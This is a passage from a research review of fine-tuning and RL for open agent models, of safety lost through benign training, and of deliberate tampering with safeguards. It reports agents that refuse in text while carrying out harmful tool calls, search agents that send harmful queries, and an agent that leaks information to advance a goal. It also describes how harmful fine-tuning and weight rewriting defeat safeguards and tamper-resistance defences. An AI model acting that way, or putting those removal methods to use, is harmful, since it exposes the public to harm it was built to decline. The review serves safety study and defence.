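Another reason the gain was large is that the model started out weak. Lyu and colleagues' model solved 31.6% of the retail tasks before training and 60.3% after. The model that Wang and colleagues downloaded for SENTINEL has half as many parameters but reasons at length before it acts, and it solved 66.4% of the retail tasks in the same benchmark before training. The two groups simulated the customers differently, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. Still, a team that only wanted a retail agent might have done better to download a different free model than to train the one Lyu and colleagues used.

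**ToolOrchestra** gives its agent access to GPT-5 and several other models, along with web search and a tool for running code. Its reward favours correct answers, low cost, speed and use of the tools the user prefers. The untrained Qwen3-8B, with only search and code tools, correctly answered 4.7% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Access to the other models raised this to 30.6%, and training raised it to 37.1%. About four-fifths of the improvement came from access to the other models.

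When Su and colleagues replaced those models with ones the agent had never used, its score fell to 22.0%. The untrained model scored only 12.6% with the same replacements, so the agent had learned a general skill in choosing helpers. The biggest practical gain was in price, with the trained agent spending an average of 9.2 cents per question across two benchmarks, against 27.6 cents for the untrained one. But anyone who uses the trained agent with GPT-5 is still a customer of OpenAI, which can refuse requests or close the account.

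LEGO-RL is the best evidence that RL still helps when the starting model is good. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B with three different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and keeps track of its work. The model's scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6.4, 5.8 and 9.4 points. These gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers tested the model on the benchmark repeatedly during training and reported its best score with each harness.

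Part of the improvement came from the agent working longer. With one harness, the average attempt grew from 47 steps to 83, and the agent used about twice as many tokens. It also checked its edits more often, and the share of attempts in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 74% to 98%. As in the SWE-Gym experiment, the choice of tasks mattered. When Du and colleagues trained the model on a random sample of tasks not screened for difficulty, it didn't improve.

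### Training as a service

A team can also rent the whole training process. Thinking Machines, the company that ran the LoRA experiments, sells a service called Tinker. The customer writes a short program describing the training, and the company runs it on its own chips. According to InfoQ (2025), customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and the company also publishes ready-made RL programs. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Thinking Machines* that customers pay by the token and can download the results. Tinker trains models with LoRA, so the company had a commercial interest in finding that LoRA works as well as full training.

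Larger cloud companies sell similar services. Amazon announced RL for OpenAI's gpt-oss and for Qwen models in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), and promised that customers wouldn't need deep expertise or large amounts of labelled data. Microsoft (2026) lowered its prices for RL on OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. These announcements are good evidence that the services exist and that the companies expect customers, but not of what the resulting agents can do, because a vendor can choose which successes to publish.

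*Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* tests one such service by comparing RL on o4-mini with imitation on GPT-4.1 mini, both closed OpenAI models. Andrew Jesson ran the test for TensorZero, a company that makes software for building and fine-tuning AI applications. RL cost 100 to 700 times as much as imitation on the same data.

| Task | Training data | Cost of RL | Result of RL | Result of imitation |
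| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding names in text | 10 examples | $65 | Better | Better still with 127 examples, for $0.41 |
| Working in a computer terminal | 2 conversations | $169 | Better | Worse |
| Retail customer service | 2 conversations | $202 | Worse | Better than RL |

RL was clearly better only on the terminal tasks. Jesson concluded that it wasn't yet worth the price for most uses. TensorZero's software supports both methods, so the company had no obvious reason to prefer either, though the article advertises the software.

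The test is weak evidence about RL in general. The two methods started from different models, and two conversations are very little to learn from. A language model graded each response by comparing it with an earlier successful one, while an RL system for agents would usually check whether the whole task had succeeded. A poor grader could explain the bad result in customer service. The cost ratio also depends on OpenAI's price of $100 an hour. A full SWE-Gym run with thousands of attempts cost roughly $900 to $3,500 on rented chips, whereas Jesson estimated that training on all the available retail data through OpenAI would cost $10,591.

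Imitation made the terminal agent worse, although it had worked well for SERA. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the difference came from the training records. SERA learned from thousands of records that included the teacher's full reasoning, while Jesson had a small number of records from a closed model.

OpenAI's checks rejected training data from ordinary public benchmarks, including text like that found in newspapers, so Jesson had to try several random samples to find data that would pass.

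OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new customers, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft was still expanding its fine-tuning service for o4-mini in April 2026, but new customers who want to train a model with RL have fewer closed models to choose from and more open ones.

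Companies that build their own models also train them on data from open ones. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights and made it available for training on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, in the last phase of training. Shen and colleagues used the same basic approach for SERA on a much smaller budget.

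### Narrow and general capability

These agents do better on a chosen kind of task, but it is much less clear how far the improvement extends. SERA's developers tested it only on SWE-bench Verified, and they gave the teacher model examples from that benchmark to show how a written request should look. The training records shared the benchmark's style, though they contained none of its solutions.

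Even a change of harness can remove a gain. Shen and colleagues found that SERA worked noticeably worse with tools that differed from those in its training. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it sometimes tried to call a "submit" tool that existed only in its training harness. Du and colleagues found a similar problem in KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another company built by training the open model Qwen3.6-35B. It scored 3.4 points higher than the original model in Claude Code, the harness its developers used for their own results, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands, a different harness. An improvement that a company accurately reports for its own product may therefore not appear in someone else's.

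Some skills carry over between tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested AgenticQwen in Alibaba's own agent system on three benchmarks of web research, a kind of task that made up less than a tenth of its training. A larger version, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 30.0% to 47.0% on one benchmark and from 37.3% to 41.7% on another. Learning to call one set of tools in the right order seems to help with other tools. This is evidence of transfer between similar office tasks. None of these experiments tested whether such training makes a model better at tasks like biology or planning a business.

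An agent with a good average score can also be unreliable. The retail benchmark measures how often an agent completes the same task three times in a row. SENTINEL raised this from 43.2% to 51.2%, so the improved agent still failed at least once on about half of the tasks. That may be good enough for a shop whose staff can correct mistakes, but not for one that lets the agent issue refunds on its own.

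Newer free models soon provide much of the improvement a small team gets from training. SERA solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. A month later, Qwen3.5-9B, a free model with less than a third of the parameters, did slightly better in a similar test without further training. In the LEGO-RL experiment, a team that waited for Qwen3.6 would have gained 3.4 of the 6.4 points without any training. The advantage from training on a company's private code or procedures should last longer, because the next public model won't have learned them.

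None of these experiments suggests that a small team can match today's leading models in general. ToolOrchestra beat GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it could call GPT-5 as a tool, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The other commercial models in these comparisons also date from 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained their own coding agent but still paid for two commercial models to audit their tasks.

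## Experiments on safety lost by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how much safety a model loses when someone modifies it with good intentions, which kinds of training cause the loss, and what it takes to repair.

### Harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then sent the models a standard set of harmful requests and had a commercial model judge the responses. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

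| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (model as downloaded) | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training all the model's weights on a hundred harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from one in sixteen to three in four. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version first trained on about 10,000 refusals initially answered none of the harmful requests, but answered 59.6% of them after training on the same hundred examples.

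A careful modifier would probably discard the models from the full-weight runs, though, because after 5,000 examples the MMLU score was barely above the 25% that guessing would give. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the model lost only three points on MMLU and would have looked fine to anyone who didn't test its refusals. The damage depends heavily on the model, since the same LoRA training raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

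How much safety a model loses also depends on the task it learns. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then used LoRA to teach it one of three skills. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after learning school mathematics and 46.4% after learning to write Python, but only 6.2% after learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

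### Does reinforcement learning do less damage?

Mathematics and code are also the usual subjects for RL with verifiable rewards. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this kind of training can leave safeguards intact. Their theory starts from the penalty for drifting from the original model, which researchers call the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training maximises

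E[reward] − β × KL(new model ‖ original model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Cho and colleagues assume that the model answers a prompt by taking one of a finite number of paths. Each path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. The best possible model under this objective takes each path with a probability proportional to

p(r) × w(r), where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

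and p(r) is the original model's probability of taking it. The share of safe responses then changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

calculated over the original model's paths. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the share of safe responses stays the same.

For example, suppose a model takes a cautious path half the time and a direct path the other half. The cautious path is always safe but never earns the reward, while the direct path is never safe but always earns it. With β = 1, the direct path gets a weight of e, or 2.72, and the cautious path a weight of 1, so safe responses fall from 50% to 1/3.72, or 27%. With β = 0.1, they almost disappear. A larger β means a stronger penalty and a smaller loss, but safe responses stay at 50% only if the reward is independent of safety, as it would be if both paths earned the same reward.

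In practice the penalty is often weak. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their smaller models and 0.001 for their largest. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes a GRPO run with no KL penalty. Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound for when independence fails, but it offers little reassurance when the penalty is this weak. If the penalty is negligible and the original model succeeds with probability p, the bound is about √(1/p − 1). At p = 0.25 the bound is 1.73, which rules nothing out because a share can't change by more than 1.

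The theory also treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change the response to a request for a weapon. The penalty doesn't directly prevent this, because the training software calculates it on the training prompts, and a mathematics or coding run has no such requests among them.

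The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. Cho and colleagues compared six RL-trained Qwen2.5 models with their starting models on five sets of harmful prompts. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the RL-trained models, but rose by 24.8 points in two models that other groups had trained by imitation.

The average makes RL look less harmful than it is, because three of the six models started as base models, which have few refusals to lose. One of these gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the largest prompt set before any RL. The models that started with refusal training became slightly less safe after RL. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest set, though it changed little on the four smaller sets. The two imitation-trained models, which had the same starting point, reached 27.5%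 and 50.3% on the largest set. RL did much less damage than imitation, but the models also learned from different data, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, since it finds that models trained to reason at length are less safe. Its best evidence comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The developers built an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model from the same base model. On one benchmark, the finished reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of prompts and the assistant to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, the figures were 15.3% and 9.8%.

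But the gap existed before RL. After the imitation stage, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of the prompts in the first benchmark, compared with 3.0% for the assistant. The later RL stage lowered the rate on that benchmark in both models. The two papers are therefore compatible if most of the safety loss comes from imitating reasoning. The two OLMo models also learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause either.

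Some of the effect comes from reasoning itself rather than from training. Users can switch reasoning on and off in Qwen3 without changing its weights. When Latif and colleagues switched it on, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The share also rose in the three other sizes, by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance.

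### Refusing to answer and refusing to act

All these tests scored written answers, but an agent can do harm through its tool calls. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate harmless records of web browsing or coding, then gave them harmful tasks of the same kind.

| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
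| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |

Lost refusals explain only part of this. Qwen2.5-7B refused more of the harmful web tasks after training but still completed four times as many, probably because it had become better at using websites. Before training, none of the three models could complete more than 6% of a separate set of harmless web tasks. This lack of skill had limited the harm they could do, and any successful agent training removes that limit. On code tasks, however, all three models refused less often after training.

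A chat test can miss the damage RL does to a model's safeguards. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching. The reward depended mainly on a correct final answer, and the objective included a KL penalty. When the researchers sent harmful requests in the ordinary way, the trained models refused about as strongly as the originals.

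When a short instruction made the models search before they could refuse, the trained models sent one harmful query after another until they found an answer. The safety of their queries fell by up to 69.6 points on a 100-point scale. The original models also became less safe with this instruction, so RL accounts for only part of the fall. Even without the instruction, the trained Llama model with web search sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases, although its refusal score was as high as before.

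Cho and colleagues' independence assumption fails in this situation. A query that closely repeats the question is more likely to find the answer, so RL rewards the model for repeating it. If the question is harmful, the query is too. RL on mathematics doesn't reward anything similar, which may be why it looks safer. Yang and colleagues ran each of their 16 configurations only once, but safety declined in all of them. They didn't test other tools, so it is unclear whether coding agents trained with RL have the same problem.

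A model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to how it will act with tools, even before anyone retrains it. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found that every one sometimes refused a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. They still counted 219 such cases after adding instructions that stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use on 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, the gap between the two equaled 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat.

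Changes to the stored procedures an agent follows can also make it less safe. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents refined such procedures using feedback from harmless tasks. They improved on those tasks by an average of 9.6 points, but also carried out more harmful requests.

### Why refusals break so easily

Guo and colleagues think that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer leads to refusal. They copied the last layer's internal state from the undamaged Llama model into the fine-tuned one as it began its response. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Starting the response with an apology also reduced the share of harmful requests answered, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with extra safety training.

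The first few words of a response seem to matter in agents too. Before agent training, every refusal Hahm and colleagues saw from Llama on web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, the model gave much higher probabilities to words that start the task. This makes sense if all the training records begin with an action, because the model learns to begin that way whatever the request.

Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safeguards more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each of 15,000 harmless examples would change a model's weights, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on different selections of 3,000. Before training, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded. This rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest effect on the weights, 12.7% with a random selection and 5.8% with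 examples from the middle of the range. Many of the most damaging examples asked for very short answers where the original model would have written long ones.

Choosing safer training data doesn't solve the problem, however. Guo and colleagues selected examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data, but after full-weight training on them, Llama still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

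### Repairs and their cost

The most direct fix is to keep some safety examples in the training data. Alssum and colleagues tested several versions of this idea from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones.

| Method | Harmful requests answered after maths training | Maths score | Harmful requests answered after code training | Code score |
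| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Dark experience replay stores some refusals along with the scores the safe model gave to each possible next token, and penalizes the new model for departing from those scores. A-GEM also stores refusals, and corrects any update that would make them less likely. Both methods needed only 250 stored examples for 5,000 mathematics problems. Learning without forgetting keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to those of the safe model, and needs no stored examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most for safety, did badly on both counts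 when the new task was code.

The methods that worked lowered scores on the new task by between zero and 4.4 points. They can also make a model too cautious. Alssum and colleagues measured this excess caution only in runs where they had deliberately made a tenth of the training data harmful. After mathematics training with replay, the model refused 14.4% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With learning without forgetting, it refused 3.0%.

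Someone who discovers the damage after modifying a model can often reverse it with a little more training. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples reduced the share of harmful requests the models answered to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, fifty safety examples were enough. Most general test scores held steady, but one version lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

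Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with 30 training prompts. At each step, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses for safety and helpfulness, and moves the weights towards the better copies while pulling them back towards the original. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the repaired model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. The small number of prompts understates the computation required, because the method generated 90,000 responses that another model had to grade. The researchers also did only one training run and had checked earlier versions on the same test prompts.

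*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that needs no further training. The researchers find the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the original model, then strengthen it in the fine-tuned model's weights. In an early test on a medical version of Llama 2, this reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%. Before this change, the medical model had refused every direct harmful request, so a test using only direct requests would have missed its weakness. The researchers report almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

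Agents need safety repairs that change their actions. Hahm and colleagues searched for opening phrases that make an agent refuse harmful tasks but continue with harmless ones. Adding the best phrase to each response raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points. A cruder opening, "I can't", made the Llama web agent refuse every harmful task but cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. Even with the best phrase, the Llama coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks.

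Someone modifying a model with RL can also protect its safety by changing the reward. Yang and colleagues subtracted points when the model's internal state at the start of a search resembled the one that precedes a harmful query. This made its searches as safe as the original model's, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more compute. They tested this fix only against the kind of instruction that had exposed the problem. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) takes a broader approach by including both safe tool use and refusals in the reward.

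### What refusal tests miss

Developers who modify a model have to notice damage to its safeguards before they can repair it, and a refusal benchmark can miss that damage even in chat. Open reasoning models usually show their reasoning to the user, so a response can end in a refusal after the reasoning has already given the harmful details. When Latif and colleagues counted harmful help in either the reasoning or the final answer, switching on Qwen3's reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. The increase was 1.7 to 9.1 points when they counted final answers alone.

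Missing answers can also make a model look safer. VibeThinker-3B reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, although the model hadn't refused anything.

The wording of the requests matters even more. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the harmful requests in another benchmark. When Latif and colleagues rewrote the same requests in 20 different styles, it complied with 91.5% of them in the most effective style. A modifier who runs the benchmark with its original wording before and after training could see no change and still have a model that complies with rephrased requests.

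An agent can behave harmfully even when it has received no harmful request to refuse. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used simulated situations in which an agent can leak information to advance a goal. Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in 4.6% of runs as downloaded and in 15.5% after fine-tuning on harmless records of tool use. Fine-tuning on a different set of tool-use data raised the rate only to 7.3%.

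## Experiments on deliberate removal of safeguards

Someone who sets out to remove a model's safeguards can train it on harmful answers and keep trying until something works. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal signals that weaken its safeguards. Every model became highly harmful under at least one of them.

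### How TamperBench scores a model

Two of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless material, six train it on harmful material, and one alters its internal signals while it runs. The result depends heavily on the details, so the researchers tried 40 versions of each kind on each of the 21 models, 7,560 in all. For each combination of model and kind, they report the most harmful version that left the model's general ability mostly intact.

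An automated judge scores each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1, with refusals close to 0 and specific, convincing answers close to 1. An average of 0.75 could mean the model answered three-quarters of the requests perfectly or answered all of them fairly well. The score doesn't show whether the instructions would work in practice.

The limit on lost ability is 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so a tampered version had to stay above 53%. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18%. Such a model may agree to anything, but it gets most things wrong and would be little help to someone planning harm. A benchmark without such a limit would exaggerate the danger and reward attackers for breaking the model.

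The limit rests on a single 560-question MMLU-Pro test. Models that lost at least 10% on it usually lost as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions. The test therefore detects broad damage, but a model could stay within the limit and still lose a particular skill. The researchers also didn't test whether tampered models could still use tools, which would matter for agents.

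### No model held

Under the worst tampering within the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74, and the ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. An attacker wouldn't have to know the best method, because each of the six kinds of harmful training produced an average score of at least 0.76 across the models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. Mistral-7B-Instruct had weaker safeguards to begin with, scoring 0.64 before any tampering.

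The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls these 21 of the most popular open models, but five were research versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. One of these, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

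Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. On the two models that had instruction training, four of the defences left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the models still became harmful.

All 21 models are small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions. The researchers also tried one kind of harmful training on two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83. These two models were not protected by their size, but two models and a shorter search are not enough to show whether the same is true of models ten times larger.

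Larger models may score higher because they give better answers, not because they lose their refusals more easily. Within the Llama 3 family, models with instruction training refused about as often after tampering as those without it, but they scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers. The score therefore reflects both how often a model complies and how capable it is. A small model that complies with every request may be able to provide very little dangerous information, so the same loss of refusals matters more in a large one.

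### Training against simulated tampering

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveyed fifteen published defences. Twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn but try to make it lose its general ability as it does, so that it is useless to the attacker.

Several of the fifteen simulate an attacker during safety training. The developer's software takes the model's current weights θ, works out what they would become after a short attack, and calls the result θ′. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce

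L(θ) + λ R(θ′).

L is the ordinary loss, which is low when the model is safe and useful. R is a penalty on the attacked version, and λ sets the penalty's weight. If the aim is to block harmful learning, R is high when the attacked version has become harmful. If the aim is self-destruction, R is high when the attacked version still works well on ordinary tasks.

The simulated attack has to be short because the software repeats it throughout training. A real attacker can choose a longer attack once the developer has published the weights and can no longer change them. Other defences have a similar weakness because they protect the model only against small changes to its weights or internal signals.

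Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences separately on each of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They attacked every combination at three intensities and tracked harmfulness and ability during training. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness rose early, at about the same point as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1, at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

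Some runs went better for the defender, as these examples at the highest intensity show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 45% to 54% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 57% to 50% |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 46% to 26% |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | never above 0.069 | fell from 43% to 38% |

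With CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, the attacked Zephyr model lost about 13% of its ability, enough to exceed TamperBench's limit. But an attacker could probably accept a model that scores 50% instead of 57%. VAA did much better. The Qwen model it protected ended up scoring close to chance, and the Zephyr model stayed safe throughout. However, VAA also lowered the Zephyr model's score at release from 66% to 43%.

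Each run used a single random seed, and all of them used the same harmful examples. The scores are also lower than TamperBench's, partly because Zloczower and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging version of the attack. They deliberately kept the attack gentle and varied only its intensity, across three levels, and how long it lasted.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer defence that tries to make harmful training ineffective. The paper first shows that hiding knowledge doesn't prevent a model from learning it. After a model's answers about certain authors were suppressed, it scored 0.032 on a test of how readily it reproduced the facts. Training on different facts about the same authors raised the score to 0.257. The proposed method finds the internal signals that change most when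 a copy of the model learns the forbidden subject, then pushes them into a range where the training algorithm gets almost no information about how to change the weights. The paper reports more resistance than older methods gave, but defences have often looked strong in their inventors' own tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these defences are applied after pre-training. Developers can also remove texts on a dangerous subject from the pre-training data. Then, even if someone removes the model's refusals, it lacks the knowledge to help with that subject.

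In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in biology by pre-training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Most of the team came from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their filter removed about 8% of the main pre-training documents, including many harmless ones, and filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. To avoid handling dangerous material, they tested the models on safer questions about related biology.

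The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on the harder form of the biology questions. They resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The best defences added after pre-training withstood less than a tenth as much training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those defences, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

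A filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. This limitation of filtering matters a great deal for agents, because an agent with a search tool could find such passages for itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the passage could also read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring for a task that requires combining dozens of papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and say they know of no test of whether the same is true of large models.

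One of the later defences, which scrambles the model's internal signals on dangerous subjects, stopped filtered models from using the passage. But it and every other defence the researchers tried failed when they combined the passage with harmful fine-tuning. Trying to teach the model false biology also failed, and often improved its score on the questions.

Filtering training data also seems to work only for removing knowledge. Models trained without toxic text don't reliably resist becoming toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness, or willingness to comply, requires no precise facts. Hacking poses a different problem, because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps its owner defend it.

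### Is the resistance real?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the Deep Ignorance result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They argue that what a model knows at release doesn't determine how fast it can learn.

They illustrate this with a model that has only two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the forbidden skill is to output x itself. The loss is then ½(ab − 1)². With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero and contains no information about x. But the slope of the loss with respect to a is (ab − 1)b = −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then outputs x exactly. With a = 0 and b = 0, the model behaves identically at release because its output is also always zero, but both slopes are zero, so it never learns the skill.

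Large models also have many different sets of weights that give exactly the same answers, and some of these sets learn faster than others. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the Deep Ignorance models to make them learn faster without changing their answers. The rewriting takes one pass over part of the model and needs no data or training. They then trained each version three times, briefly, on biology questions.

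| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row is the most damaging to O'Brien and colleagues' case. An unfiltered model trained on all the biology looked about as resistant as the filtered one, only because its weights were written differently. An attacker can also rewrite weights to make a model less resistant. After such a rewrite, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the ordinary unfiltered model did.

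Rosati and colleagues go too far, though, when they call the original resistance simply an artefact. A model can memorize the questions it trains on, so the new questions are a better test of knowledge. On those, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, down from almost fifteen. With three runs each and a spread of several points, the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The attack also used a basic training algorithm and lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original tests. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues say more cautiously that filtering may still slow an attack, but that a developer can't guarantee resistance by showing that the knowledge is missing.

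O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have replied. In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) published a stronger version of the idea in *DETER*, though not as an answer to the criticism. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they filtered medical texts out of the pre-training data and, at regular intervals, trained the model to predict some of the removed texts badly. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model, with about one billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

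Filtering alone thus failed after 100,000 tokens in this experiment, but withstood 300 million in Deep Ignorance. The two experiments used different models, subjects and tests. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas Deep Ignorance used factual questions. Figures for resistance therefore need to be reported with what the attacker was trying to recover.

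### Why inventors and outside testers disagree

According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report that a model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best ones last a few hundred training steps. Part of the gap comes from the different units, since one step usually covers several examples. The rest is mostly because the other researchers try harder to break the defences.

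TamperBench shows how this happens. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack on Qwen3-8B, and the defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every model and version of the defence they tried. A developer who tested only the weak attack could honestly report that the defence worked very well. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on two other defences, in which changing the random seed or the training software was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

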